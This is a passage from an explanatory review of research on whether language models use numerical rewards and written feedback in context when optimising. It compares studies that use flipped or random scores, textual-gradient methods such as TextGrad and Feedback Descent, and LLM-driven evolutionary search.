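The model answers each query only once, so there is no resampling baseline. The altered feedback is more informative. The table shows Llama's final accuracy (%) when the program sampled from the history at random.

| What the context contained | Banking77 | CLINC150 (150 categories) |
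|---|---|---|
| No history | 17.2 | 24.6 |
| All answers, no feedback | 30.8 | 38.8 |
| All answers, inverted feedback | 28.2 | 44.8 |
| All answers, true feedback | 45.8 | 58.2 |
| Correct answers only | 66.0 | 81.4 |

True feedback beat inverted feedback by 17.6 points on one task and 13.4 on the other. The program kept all answers in both conditions, so this gap is good evidence that the feedback itself influenced the model. However, removing the wrong answers added another 20 to 23 points. In that condition, the program used the reward to choose what the model saw, and the model only had to follow correct examples.

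Monea and colleagues call the gains negligible when feedback was absent or inverted. That is true when the context contains the whole history, but with random sampling these gains were 11 to 20 points. Seeing its own answers without feedback evidently helped Llama, perhaps by making its choice of category names more consistent.

Correct answers are more useful in this task because they contain more information. With 77 categories, a correct answer identifies the right one, while a wrong answer still leaves 76 possibilities. A correct answer is as good as a labelled example, so a context full of them allows ordinary in-context learning. Monea and colleagues point out that the model still has to find those answers itself. In another experiment, they replaced the category names with meaningless codes. Llama's accuracy on CLINC150 rose from 0.8 to 27.6 per cent with correct answers only, and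 models did not improve without rewards.

### Numerical rewards for repeated attempts

Optimisation usually means trying the same problem repeatedly. Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) studied this case in *Reward Is Enough*. They gave the model all the earlier attempts that fit in its context, with their numerical rewards. In the main version, they alternated between prompting the model for a completely different response and prompting it for one that would earn a higher reward. They compared this with best-of-N, a resampling baseline.

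| Task | Model | Best-of-N | With past attempts and rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 (problems solved) | GPT-4.1 | 49% | 90% |
| ScienceWorld (best score, out of 100) | GPT-4.1 mini | 75 | 88 |
| Unseen abstracts (overlap with the original) | GPT-4.1 mini | 0.44 | 0.59 |

In Game of 24, the model must combine four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. A single attempt succeeded 6 per cent of the time. If every problem were equally hard, 50 independent attempts would solve about 95 per cent of them (1 − 0.94⁵⁰), but best-of-N solved only 49 per cent. The model evidently kept failing on the same problems, so part of the gain from showing it scored attempts could come from seeing the old attempts and trying something else, rather than from the scores.

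Each attempt in this game also receives more than one score. GPT-4.1 itself rates each step by whether the remaining numbers can still make 24. In one attempt with 4, 9, 10 and 13, the model computed 9 + 10 = 19 and 19 − 13 = 6, and both steps earned the top mark of 3. It then added 6 and 4, which earned 0. Multiplying them instead would have made 24. These numeric marks are much less vague than one score for the whole attempt because they show exactly which step was wrong.

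Song and colleagues found that performance fell when they set all rewards to zero, and also when they removed the rewards and always asked for a different answer. Neither test isolates the effect of the scores. Setting every reward to zero gives the model misleading information instead of removing information, because it suggests that every attempt failed. The second test changes the instruction as well as the reward. Song and colleagues did not measure performance with reversed rewards.

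Their best evidence comes from the abstracts. GPT-4.1 mini tried to write the abstracts of 30 papers from their titles. The papers were published after its training data ended, so it could not have memorised them. The reward was the share of the original's wording that appeared in the attempt. The best of 1,024 independent attempts reached 0.44. When the model saw its past attempts and rewards, the score kept rising for 200 rounds and reached 0.59, with about a fifth as many attempts. But this measure doesn't penalise extra words, so longer abstracts tend to score higher. The model may have written more because its longer attempts had scored higher, in which case it used the scores but learned little about the papers. It may also have written more simply because it kept revising. Reversing the rewards would help to distinguish these explanations.

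The method also did well on creative writing, where an automatic judge preferred its texts to those from best-of-N 94 per cent of the time. On problems from AIME, a school mathematics competition, it raised Qwen3-32B's score from 22.5 to 46.7 per cent, compared with 43.3 per cent for the better of two methods that use written self-criticism.

Song and colleagues also measured how rewards affect attention in Qwen3-32B. They randomly assigned a reward of 1 or 10 to each past attempt and measured how much attention the model gave it. Attention was related to the reward in 597 of the 2,048 attention heads tested (heads are parallel units within an attention layer), compared with about 102 expected by chance. Some heads attended more to high-reward attempts and others to low-reward ones. This shows that the rewards affect the model's computation, but not that they improve its answers.

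Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) make a stronger claim in *OPT-BENCH*, which tests 19 models, some newer than those used in OPRO. They write that strong models succeed by "interpreting numerical feedback as directional gradients". Twenty of the 30 tasks are machine-learning competitions, where a model improves a program that makes predictions. The other ten are NP-hard problems, such as finding short routes, which have no known efficient exact method. At each of up to 20 steps, the model sees its past solutions, their results and any error messages. In the resampling baseline, the same model sees no history.

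On the machine-learning tasks, GPT-4o did better with the history on 18 of 20 tasks after 20 steps. The next-best models did better with it on 15, several others on 14, and DeepSeek-V3.1 on 11. If the history made no difference, a model would still do better with it on 14 or more tasks about 6 per cent of the time, so some of the individual results are weak evidence. Together, though, the results suggest that stronger models benefit from a history. Two small models, with three and seven billion weights, did better with the history on only six tasks each, so they did worse with it overall.

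On the NP-hard problems, the history hardly mattered. With it, GPT-4o beat the baseline on four of ten problems, and all but one of the other models did so on between four and seven. Li and colleagues explain that error messages in these problems give no direction. But a message that a route visits the same point twice identifies the fault, whereas an accuracy figure on a machine-learning task does not. If direction were what mattered, one might expect the history to help more on the NP-hard problems than on the machine-learning tasks. Their baseline removes the old programs and error messages along with the scores, so the gains on machine-learning tasks may come from any of these.

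### Reversed, random and missing scores

Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) altered the scores directly in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*. Their abstract mentions four benchmarks, but the paper reports results for three: ScienceWorld and two sets of short programming problems, HumanEval+ and MBPP+. The main experiment used Qwen-3.5-9B, which has nine billion weights, on 40 tasks from each benchmark. The model tried each programming task 50 times and each ScienceWorld task ten times. After every attempt, the program added the attempt and its score to the history. The prompt for a programming task contained ten past attempts chosen at random.

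The researchers ran this loop in four ways, with true, flipped, random or missing scores. Flipping reversed the scale, so a program that passed 90 per cent of its tests would get a score of 10 per cent. The resampling baseline was the average score of attempts made without any history.

Kwon and colleagues showed a model true, flipped, random or no scores for its own attempts. With true scores, the model clearly beat the baseline on all three benchmarks. With flipped scores, it stayed well above the baseline, though slightly below the true-score curve on the programming tasks. Random and missing scores gave almost the same curves as true ones. If the model had followed the scores as a gradient, flipping them should have made its results worse.

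The experiment is too small to rule out a useful effect. On HumanEval+, the model finished 3.7 percentage points higher with true scores than with none, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −5.6 to 13.0. The paper gives no such interval for flipped scores. Results for individual tasks are also less one-sided than the averages. On half of the MBPP+ tasks where the model improved, it did better with true scores than with either random or flipped ones, although chance alone would produce a fair number of such cases.

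In this loop, different scores can lead to different attempts, which then enter the history. Kwon and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in which every condition used the same five attempts. They tested GPT-5 nano, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and three open models with four to nine billion weights. Of 360 combinations of model and programming task, 213 showed no improvement over the baseline. Another 133 improved, but did at least as well with random or flipped scores. Only 14 improved and did best with true scores. This count probably understates the effect of the scores because it counts ties against them. If the conditions had differed only by luck and never tied, true scores should have come first in about a third of the 147 improved cases, or roughly 49.

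#### What the model copies

A third experiment measured how often Qwen-3.5-9B repeated a program from its history. Without any history, 16.3 per cent of its programs happened to match one of the ten stored attempts. Showing it those attempts without scores raised the figure to 34.3 per cent. Kwon and colleagues also tracked the worst and best attempt in each set.

| Condition | Repeats the worst attempt | Repeats the best attempt |
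|---|---|---|
| No history | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| History without scores | 3.1% | 1.8% |
| History with true scores | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| History with this attempt's score flipped | 3.0% | 1.6% |

By this measure, the scores do steer the model. True scores made it repeat the best attempt more and the worst attempt less, and flipping a score reversed the effect. Kwon and colleagues call the effect small. Adding scores to a history without any changed an attempt's probability at most 14 per cent as much as showing the attempt did. But replacing a true score with a flipped one had a larger effect, about 27 per cent of the effect of showing the attempt in the case of the worst attempt, and the model repeated the best attempt almost twice as often with its true score as with a flipped one. The more serious limit is that copying the best attempt only matches its score, and these figures do not show whether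 the scores help the model choose what to change to improve on it.

The order of the attempts mattered much more. Moving the best attempt to the end of the history raised its repeat rate from 3.0 to 13.2 per cent, with no change to its score. This suggests another way OPRO could improve without the model using the scores. OPRO puts its best solutions last, so a model that tends to copy recent text will copy good ones. Telling the model not to repeat old attempts, or marking them all as failures, had almost no effect.

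Kwon and colleagues then damaged the attempts themselves. On MBPP+, the model's average score was 0.245 with the history from a full run. It was 0.243 after they shuffled the middle lines of each program, 0.251 after they mixed lines from different attempts and 0.242 after they inserted an error that stopped the program from running. The average fell to 0.122 when the history contained attempts at a different task, and to 0.102 when it contained random fragments of code.

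They conclude that the improvement comes from imitation. In their view, the attempts help because they have the right form and concern the right task, much as examples do in ordinary in-context learning. They cite Min and colleagues (2022), who found that giving examples random labels does little harm to in-context learning. They also argue that what a model can achieve this way depends on what it already knew.

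The damaged attempts support this only in part. A shuffled program still contains most of the right lines, which a competent programmer could use. The comparison has no condition without a history, so it is unclear how much the undamaged attempts helped. On ScienceWorld, attempts at a different task gave an average of −43.0, barely worse than the −42.2 from the model's own history. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the attempts must concern the right task. The ScienceWorld attempts also record what happened after each action, so removing the final score leaves a good deal of feedback in the context.

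### Do the results conflict?

The experiments differ in ways that could explain much of the disagreement.

| Study | Models | Feedback | History | Main controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monea and colleagues | 0.5 to 72 billion weights | "Right" or "wrong" in words | Up to thousands of other queries | Feedback inverted or removed |
| Song and colleagues | Mainly GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini | Numbers, often for each step | Up to 50 attempts, or 200 for abstracts | Best-of-N; rewards set to zero |
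| Li and colleagues | 19, including GPT-4o | Results and error messages | Up to 20 steps | No history |
| Kwon and colleagues | Six small or mid-range models | One number per attempt | Usually ten attempts | Scores flipped, random or missing |

The form of the feedback appears to matter. In an additional ScienceWorld experiment, Kwon and colleagues replaced the numbers with four labels, from "failure" to "success". Flipping the labels lowered performance, whereas flipping the numbers had made no clear difference. Monea and colleagues also gave feedback in words, and they too found a large gap between true and inverted feedback. A model may find it easier to act on the word "failure" than on a low number.

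The ScienceWorld experiments used the same benchmark but differed in other ways. Song and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 mini a reward after each action, so a single useful step stood out. Kwon and colleagues gave a smaller model one total for each attempt and told it to reply with an action and no explanation. When Kwon and colleagues let the model write a short thought before a programming answer, it repeated the best attempt 5.7 per cent of the time and the worst 1.3 per cent, compared with 3.0 and 2.5 per cent without the thought. They did not try this with flipped scores, so the model may have judged the old programs for itself instead of using the scores. But the result suggests that models could make more use of scores when they can reason before answering, as Monea and colleagues also suspect.

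Ignoring a false score can be reasonable, since a model that can read code may recognise a correct program even if its score is zero. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments can't distinguish a model that fails to understand the scores from one that understands them and prefers its own judgement. With meaningless category codes or the abstract of an unseen paper, the model has much less to judge by, and rewards appear to have helped most on those tasks.

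Kwon and colleagues repeated the main ScienceWorld experiment with Llama 3.1 8B and got a similar result, but their study is recent and other groups have had little time to test it. They did not test models with more than 100 billion weights, and none of the four studies covers the strongest models of 2026. For small and mid-range models that see one number per attempt, the evidence is fairly good that the numbers add little. The claim that stronger models get a direction from scores has not yet been tested as directly. The abstract-writing task could be used to test it. If the scores steer the model, flipping them should stop the overlap from rising from 0.44 to 0.59, and might push it below what independent attempts achieve.

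## Does written feedback act as a gradient?

A model given only a score has to work out what to change, and some models improve almost as much when the scores are reversed. Written feedback can specify what to change. A guessing game shows how much this could help.

Suppose someone picks a whole number from 1 to 1,024. If every wrong guess gets the reply "higher" or "lower", a guesser who always picks the middle of the remaining range halves it each time and needs about 10 guesses. If the only reply is "wrong", each guess eliminates one number, and finding the right one takes about 512 guesses on average. "Higher" or "lower" gives a direction but not a size, so it provides less information than a gradient, but it still makes the search about fifty times faster than "wrong" does.

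A numerical score can work just as well as directional feedback if the guesser knows what it measures. For example, if the score is the distance to the answer and a guess of 1 scores 699, the answer must be 700. Directional feedback helps most when the guesser doesn't know how the score relates to the answer, as is usually the case when a model revises a prompt or a program.

### Giving a model the direction

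In 2023, Nie and colleagues tested whether directional feedback helps GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 optimise. The models had to minimise a hidden function of two numbers in ten trials of up to ten steps each. At each step, a model received its earlier choices and the resulting values, plus feedback in some conditions. The directional feedback was the function's true derivative. The non-directional feedback identified which number to change, but not whether to raise or lower it. The researchers chose four functions whose minimum is not at (0, 0), because the models were quick to guess that point for any problem.

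GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both did better with feedback than with values alone, and their final answers were about as good as those of gradient descent with a small fixed step. GPT-4 gained more than GPT-3.5, even from less informative feedback.

In another condition, the same model first read the list of past attempts and wrote a one-sentence suggestion, such as to increase one of the numbers. This helped more than values alone but less than the true derivative. The suggestion added no information to the list, so the gain must have come from making the model work out a direction before it chose. This fits what Kwon and colleagues found, that a short written thought made a model favour its better attempts.

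Nie and colleagues also had one model write instructions for another, which wrote poems with a set number of syllables per line. A program counted the syllables and reported whether each line needed more or fewer. The poems improved, but the loop rejected any instruction that lowered the reward, so the reward was very unlikely to fall.

In both tasks, a program computed the exact direction. The experiments suggest that models can follow a correct direction when told to, but did not include a false one. A simple test would be to swap "more" and "fewer" in the poem task. The poems should get worse if the model follows the direction, but not if it only needs a reminder to count syllables.

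### Feedback on molecules

Lee and colleagues came closer to such a test with Feedback Descent. In this loop, a model reads all the earlier feedback and revises the best solution so far, and the program keeps the revision only if an evaluator prefers it. In their most demanding experiment, the model designed molecules to bind to six proteins, starting from three simple compounds and running for 1,000 steps. A simulation predicted how tightly each molecule would bind, and the score combined this prediction with a measure of how drug-like the molecule was. The written feedback described the molecule's chemical properties, its simulated binding and its similarity to known compounds.

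The table shows the average score and the results for two of the proteins, ADRB1 and PPARG. Higher is better.

| Feedback | Average of six | ADRB1 | PPARG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full written feedback | 9.91 | 10.62 | 10.19 |
| Only "better" or "worse" | 8.17 | 5.86 | 8.00 |
| None (independent attempts) | 8.13 | 6.19 | 8.63 |
| Written feedback about other molecules | 7.81 | 6.60 | 6.78 |

Full feedback beat all three controls on every protein. ADRB1 accounts for nearly half of its average lead over the "better" or "worse" control, but full feedback still leads by an average of 1.14 points on the other five proteins. This is good evidence that the content of the feedback mattered.

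The effect of mismatched feedback is less clear. Lee and colleagues note that it did worse than no feedback, but almost all of that difference comes from one protein, PPARG, and mismatched feedback did better on three of the six proteins. They also shuffled part of the feedback and report that performance declined gradually as they shuffled more. But on two of the three proteins they tested, shuffling a quarter of the feedback did more harm than shuffling half, which suggests the results vary a good deal between runs.

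The experiment also doesn't show whether feedback helps by giving the model a direction or by giving it information. A comparison with known compounds can supply useful chemistry to copy, even if it doesn't indicate how to change the current molecule. A control experiment could give the model the same facts about known compounds without comparing them to its own attempt.

Lee and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument for direction. If the changes the feedback suggests are, on average, proportional to the true gradient, the number of steps needed doesn't depend on how many coordinates the problem has. With random sampling, the remaining error on a simple hill shrinks in proportion to N^(−2/d), where N is the number of samples and d is the number of coordinates. Halving the error therefore takes twice as many samples with two coordinates and 1,024 times as many with 20.

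The argument assumes that written feedback points along the gradient, which is the claim in dispute. Random sampling is also a weak baseline, since the number of scores needed to estimate slopes from their differences grows only in proportion to d.

### Borrowing the chain rule

In most methods that use the term "textual gradient", a language model writes the criticism. ProTeGi, which Pryzant and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses such criticism to improve a prompt. It runs the prompt on a batch of training questions, and a language model reviews some of the wrong answers and describes flaws in the prompt that might have caused them. The model then writes new versions of the prompt to fix those flaws. Beam search tests the versions and keeps several of the best for the next round, so ProTeGi combines written criticism with selection.

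TextGrad, by Yuksekgonul and colleagues, extends the idea to systems where several models work in sequence. It imitates the chain rule, which training algorithms use to find how an early part of a system affects the final loss. Suppose a setting θ produces an output y = 3θ, and the loss is (y − 12)². At θ = 2, y is 6. The loss changes at a rate of 2(6 − 12) = −12 as y changes, and y changes at a rate of 3 as θ changes. The chain rule multiplies these rates to get −36, so a small increase in θ lowers the loss by about 36 times that increase.

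In TextGrad, one model call criticises the output, and another uses that criticism to explain how the prompt should change to improve the output. Melcer and colleagues match these operations to those of gradient-based optimisation. The last row of the table draws on *When Gradients Collide* (Darshan and Divekar, 2026), which points out that written comments, unlike numerical gradients, have no magnitude and no angle between them.

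| Gradient descent | Textual counterpart |
|---|---|
| Adjustable quantity | The prompt |
| Loss | A text that sets the model's answer beside the correct one |
| Derivative for the output | A reply to the question of how the answer should change |
| Chain rule | A reply to the question of how the prompt should change to bring this about |
| Adding gradients | Joining the comments into one text |
| Step | A rewrite of the prompt |
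| Step size | None |
| Size of a gradient, or angle between two | None |

Written feedback has no step size, so nothing limits how much a rewrite changes. A model asked to fix one sentence may rewrite the whole prompt.

The row for the chain rule leaves out a bigger difference. In the worked example, the rate of 3 is a fact about the system, and an algorithm can compute it exactly. But the model that criticises a prompt guesses, rather than measures, how the answer depends on the prompt, using what it knows about prompts in general. A textual gradient is therefore a hypothesis about what would help, and someone still has to test it.

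### Wrong answers in the feedback

Melcer and colleagues tested the gradient hypothesis by removing or corrupting parts of such a method. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered the questions, wrote the criticism and revised the prompt. The questions came from GPQA Diamond (expert-level science questions), Web of Lies (puzzles about who is telling the truth) and Multistep Arithmetic (sums with invented operations). Each run began with a plain instruction, which the model revised ten times, each time after three training questions.

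In "naive" runs, every new prompt replaced the old one, as in gradient descent. In "validated" runs, the program generated three new prompts at each step, tested them on 50 separate questions and kept the best only if it beat the current prompt. The researchers did 30 naive runs and 5 validated runs of each configuration. Validated runs used far more text, and the experiments cost about $42,500 at standard prices.

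To corrupt the feedback, they replaced the correct answer to each training question with a wrong or random one. On GPQA, for example, the feedback always named the next option along. These are the main results for naive runs:

| Change to the method | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| Wrong answers in the feedback | No significant loss on any dataset |
| No correct answers in the feedback | Significant loss on Web of Lies only |
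| One request for a better prompt instead of three gradient-like steps | Significant loss on Web of Lies only |
| No training questions at all, only a request to improve the prompt | Significant loss on at least two datasets |

The training questions evidently helped, but the correct answers to them mattered surprisingly little. In Web of Lies, leaving the answers out did more harm than making them wrong, possibly because a wrong answer still shows what kind of answer the puzzle requires.

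The researchers made 12 comparisons between right and wrong answers across naive and validated runs. None was close to significant, and the lowest p-value was about 0.20. They made 12 more comparisons with a second model judging the answers, and again found no significant loss.

#### How much the null results show

A test's power is its probability of detecting a real effect of a given size. When power is low, failing to find an effect is weak evidence that there isn't one. Melcer and colleagues calculated the power to detect a large effect, a difference in average accuracy of 0.8 standard deviations. For the comparison between right and wrong answers, the power was 0.79 for each naive test and 0.12 for each validated test.

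The validated tests therefore show almost nothing, since each would miss even a large effect 88 per cent of the time. The naive tests are much more likely to detect one. Each dataset had two naive tests, and if a large effect existed in both, the chance of missing it twice would be about 4 per cent. But on the same assumptions, a naive test would detect a smaller difference, of half a standard deviation, only about a third of the time.

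These results are evidence against the gradient hypothesis, but they come from one model and one implementation. They do not show that correct answers are useless.

A real gradient could also produce some of these results. If the model keeps running out of space or giving up too early, this fault appears on every question, and feedback averaged over many questions could reveal it even if every reference answer is wrong. But this explanation does not fit another experiment, in which training continued for 100 steps and passed through the same 30 questions ten times. We would expect gradient descent to start memorising the training answers, including wrong ones. The prompts did not, although they had plenty of room for 30 answers. There were only five runs per configuration, so this result is suggestive rather than conclusive.

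#### What the prompts had learned

Melcer and colleagues think most of the gains come from instructions about format and general approach. The new prompts tell the model to reason step by step, to be concise enough to stay within the length limit, or to avoid answering "unknown". They rarely contain anything specific to one question.

One successful prompt for Web of Lies shows how this can happen. When the researchers tested its eight parts separately, one had a clear effect on accuracy. That part told the model never to accept "unknown" prematurely because the puzzles always have definite answers. The claim is false, since a few puzzles can't be settled. But the model used "unknown" far too often, so the instruction still raised its accuracy.

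They traced the rule to a mistaken criticism. A model acting as judge had claimed that three people in a puzzle were all telling the truth, although it was impossible to determine whether one of them was. Later steps turned this error into a general rule. When the feedback used the true answers, it had to allow "unknown" as an answer, and the resulting prompts contained milder advice that the model often failed to follow.

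The benefit of validated runs also came mainly from selection. In a follow-up on Web of Lies, testing five new prompts at each step gave a significant improvement over naive runs, but testing a single new prompt and rejecting it if it was worse did not. In that setting, having more candidates to choose from helped more than rejecting bad changes.

Together with the molecule experiment, this suggests that feedback matters most when it contains facts about the thing the model is changing. The chemical feedback described the molecule, but the correct answers to three science questions give little information about how to change a prompt, so Claude may have relied on its general knowledge of good prompts.

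### Long chains of models

TextGrad was designed for systems with many parts, where the chain rule is most useful. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Textual Equilibrium Propagation for Deep Compound AI Systems*, found that TextGrad's feedback gets worse as the chain grows. They lengthened a four-step pipeline for writing and testing code to as many as 20 steps, adding only steps that tidied the code, for instance by reformatting it or improving its documentation.

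Making the chain five times as long, from four steps to 20, made the feedback about 16 times as long, from about 2,000 tokens to more than 32,000. The feedback grew because each model passed on the comments it received and added its own. Chen and colleagues call this an exploding textual gradient, after the exploding gradients that can occur when training deep networks.

Summarising the feedback at each step keeps it short but removes detail. With summarised feedback, the share of steps that improved their output after receiving feedback fell from 36 to 5 per cent as the chain grew. Chen and colleagues compare this to a vanishing gradient, which shrinks towards zero as it passes through a deep network. The loss is worse for text, because a numerical gradient that has shrunk to a millionth of its size still has a direction, and an algorithm can scale it up again. If "fix the undefined variable"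 becomes "improve code quality", the optimiser can't recover the specific problem by scaling up the feedback.

Their own method gives each model a local critic instead of passing comments back along the chain. With it, the share of useful updates fell only from 37 to 33 per cent. The researchers were testing a rival to TextGrad on a chain they had artificially lengthened, so the figures may overstate the problem in practical systems. But TextGrad also did poorly in ordinary systems with two to four adjustable parts, scoring below a simple request to reason step by step on two of four benchmarks. On HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several documents, it scored 24.9, compared with 33.9 for the simple request.

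### Several goals at once

Numerical gradients can also be combined when two goals conflict. Suppose one goal has the gradient (2, 1) and another has (−1, 1), and we want to raise both scores. A step along the first gradient would lower the second score. The PCGrad method removes the part of the first gradient that opposes the second, leaving (1.5, 1.5). A small step in that direction still raises the first score and leaves the second almost unchanged.

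Comments have no equivalent operation. Darshan and Divekar note that one cannot project a request for a more specific rule about coherence against a request for a simpler rule about fluency. Some researchers convert comments into vectors and compare the vectors. In one example from *MAPGD* (2025), one comment is a request for clearer labels and another is a request for more varied examples. Their cosine similarity is 0.13, which means that they are nearly unrelated, and an editor could easily follow both. The paper treats this value as strong disagreement, but vectors pointing in opposite directions have a similarity of −1.

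Darshan and Divekar studied what happens when one prompt has several goals. Their prompt told Qwen3-8B how to rate summaries for fluency, relevance, coherence and consistency. Over 12 steps, a larger model compared Qwen3-8B's ratings with those of human experts, wrote criticism and revised the instructions. They measured success by the rank correlation with the human ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement.

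In 6 of 10 configurations, no revised prompt beat the original instruction to rate each summary from 1 to 5. Working on one criterion at a time gave the clearest improvement, raising the average correlation from 0.274 to 0.305. The researchers attribute the failures to two separate problems.

They call one of them gradient dilution. A judge model rated how closely each set of comments focused on a single criterion, on a scale from 1 to 10. The average was 9.0 when the critic dealt with one criterion at a time and 3.7 when it dealt with all four together. The model that rewrote the prompt followed the comments closely in both cases, so the researchers conclude that the problem lay in the comments. But the scale measures focus on a single criterion, so comments about four criteria will tend to score lower even if they are useful.

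In an experiment with the newer DeepSeek v4 models, handling all criteria together again made the comments half as focused. Yet the correlation rose by 0.039 whether the critic handled the criteria together or separately, as long as a single model did the rewriting. All configurations with one shared prompt improved and ended slightly above the average for separate prompts, although they also started higher. The failure to improve with Qwen3 may therefore be partly due to the limitations of those models.

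The other problem is interference between instructions. The researchers picked the best instruction for each criterion from the separate runs and put all four into one prompt. The correlation fell to 0.220, below the original prompt's 0.284. They suggest that long instructions drew attention away from short ones, since the fluency instruction had grown to about 800 tokens while the relevance instruction still had about four. This explanation fits poorly, because the correlation for relevance rose from 0.208 with the original prompt to 0.257, while the correlation for consistency fell to 0.105.

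Whatever the cause, the drop shows that improvements to separate parts of a prompt don't always add up. The same is true of large steps along numerical gradients, but a numerical method can take smaller steps.

### How much feedback to show

Anyone who sets up a loop like this must also decide how much feedback to show the model at once. In *Understanding the Challenges in Iterative Generative Optimization with LLMs*, Nie, Daull and colleagues (2026) tested three such decisions, each similar to one made in ordinary training.

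In ordinary training, averaging over more examples per update gives a more accurate estimate of the gradient. In one experiment, a model revised a prompt after seeing 1, 3 or 5 examples at a time, on eight sets of reasoning problems. One example worked best on three sets, three examples on another three and five on the remaining two. Larger batches often helped early on, but the gains then levelled off. All versions made the same number of updates, so those with larger batches saw more examples in total, but they had no consistent advantage. Each version was run only three times, and some of the differences could be due to chance.

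Another decision is how long to wait before giving feedback. A model wrote programs to play eight Atari games and revised them either after every move or after a longer stretch of play. Revising after every move worked better in four games, including *Freeway*, and waiting longer worked better in the other four, including *Space Invaders*. Waiting may have helped in *Space Invaders* because longer stretches can reveal the delayed effects of a move.

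The starting point mattered too. For two machine-learning competitions, the researchers gave the model either a single function to improve or the same task split into several functions. In the first competition, the best result from the split version beat 86.6 per cent of human submissions, compared with 72.7 per cent for the single function. In the second, the single function did better, beating 75.6 per cent of submissions compared with 54.6 per cent for the split version. These are the best of five runs, however, and in the first competition the two versions were almost equal on average.

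The choices also interact. In another experiment, the model improved the code that lets an AI agent carry out tasks on a computer. Showing the model half of each record of the agent's work instead of a tenth raised the score from 0.40 to 0.60 with one starting design but lowered it from 0.53 to 0.47 with another. Each score comes from only 15 tasks, so the fall is a difference of one task. A rule for dividing the available space between more tasks and longer records gave near-best results when the researchers transferred it from one set of tasks to a second, but transfer from the second set to the first was less reliable.

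Nie, Daull and colleagues still find the comparison with ordinary training useful. They hope research will produce reliable default settings, as it did for neural networks. This is a more modest use of the metaphor, as a source of questions whose answers may differ from those for ordinary training.

### If the methods work, does the metaphor matter?

Defenders of textual gradients can reply that the methods often work, whatever they are called. Melcer and colleagues agree that the methods usually produce a good prompt and that the metaphor has led to successful designs. Feedback Descent raised the accuracy of a system based on Qwen3-8B from 35 to 60 per cent on HoVer, a set of claims to check against documents.

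The results are less impressive in comparisons with other methods. Feedback Descent claims in its abstract an advantage over GEPA, which also uses written feedback to improve prompts, but each method won four of their eight comparisons. In the molecule experiment, TextGrad averaged 7.89, slightly less than independent attempts with no feedback. Lee and colleagues attribute this to TextGrad using only the latest molecule, while their own method uses the accumulated feedback.

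People who take the metaphor literally may also spend effort on work that usually brought little benefit in the experiments by Melcer and colleagues. They will collect accurate answers, pass criticism back through every part of a system and expect steady progress from many small steps. In the experiments, accurate answers made no detectable difference, a single request usually did as well as three gradient-like steps, and accuracy on the training questions was about the same after ten passes as after one. For the Web of Lies puzzles, it was more useful to write five candidate prompts at each step and test them all.

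## Do language models search as hill-climbers do?

Writing five candidate prompts, testing them and keeping the best is a form of hill-climbing if each candidate is a small change to the current prompt. Hill-climbing can stop at a local optimum, so a search method has to divide its attempts between refining the best solutions so far and exploring different ones that might be better. Language models tend to favour refinement, which helps in some kinds of search and does serious harm in others.

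### How a hill-climber gets stuck

Suppose the possible solutions are the whole numbers from 1 to 9, with these scores:

| Solution | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 9 | 6 |

A hill-climber that starts at 1 and moves one place at a time will climb to 3, which scores 5. Both neighbours score less, so it rejects them and stops at this local optimum. The best solution is 8, but the hill-climber could reach it only by passing through solutions that score 4 and 2.

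Simulated annealing sometimes accepts a worse solution. If a change lowers the score by d, the method accepts it with probability e^(−d/T), where T is a "temperature" that falls during the run. At T = 2, it accepts the move from 3 to 4 (d = 1) with probability 0.61 and the move from 4 to 5 (d = 2) with probability 0.37. At T = 0.2, these probabilities are 0.007 and 0.00005. The method therefore explores early in the run and behaves like a hill-climber later.

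A hill-climber can also escape a local optimum by taking longer steps. A jump from 3 to 7 raises the score from 5 to 7, so even a strict hill-climber would accept it. Whether a solution is a local optimum depends on both the scores and the changes the search can make. A language model can rewrite a whole program in one attempt, so it may be able to cross gaps that would stop a method limited to small changes.

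### Who does the climbing?

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve are the best-known systems that use language models to search for better programs. In both, a program outside the model selects which solutions to keep. Li describes FunSearch as a language model paired with an evolutionary procedure that maintains a population of programs. AlphaEvolve, a similar system from 2025, uses Google's Gemini models.

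In *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues built a simplified loop modelled on AlphaEvolve. When the task is to find a short route through a set of cities, each round works like this:

1. The program picks up to three "parents" from the best fifth of a pool of 40 routes, favouring those with higher scores.
2. The model sees the parents with their scores and writes a better route. The program asks for ten new routes in total.
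3. The program scores the new routes, adds them to the pool and deletes all but the best 40.

The model proposes changes to routes but never decides which routes to keep. As with OPRO, such a loop can find better routes even if the model ignores the scores, provided some of its changes happen to help. The quality of the proposed changes varies a great deal between models.

### Many small improvements

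Zhang and colleagues ran their loop with 15 models on eight tasks. Each run lasted 30 rounds, and they ran each combination of model and task twice. Besides finding routes, the models wrote prompts for summarising or simplifying text, equations to fit data from oscillating systems, and rules for packing items into as few bins as possible. On each task, all models started with the same pool of solutions.

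The researchers measured each model's zero-shot ability, which was its best score in 12 attempts without earlier solutions to work from. This score predicted the final result fairly well, but models with similar zero-shot ability often finished far apart. A Mistral model with 24 billion weights ranked seventh on zero-shot ability and first after the search. DeepSeek-V3 led after the first round but finished fifth.

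The breakthrough rate, meaning how often a run beat its own best score, explained about twice as much of the variation in final results as zero-shot ability did. Strong runs made frequent small improvements, while weak ones made an occasional large improvement and then stalled.

This is less surprising than it sounds, because a run's final score is its starting score plus all of its improvements. A run with more improvements will therefore usually finish higher, whatever caused them. A related measure, the share of new solutions that beat their parents, has a similar but weaker problem, because it concerns single changes rather than the record of the whole run. This share also predicted the final result much better than zero-shot ability did. Models that made larger changes did worse on average, apparently because fewer of their changes were improvements.

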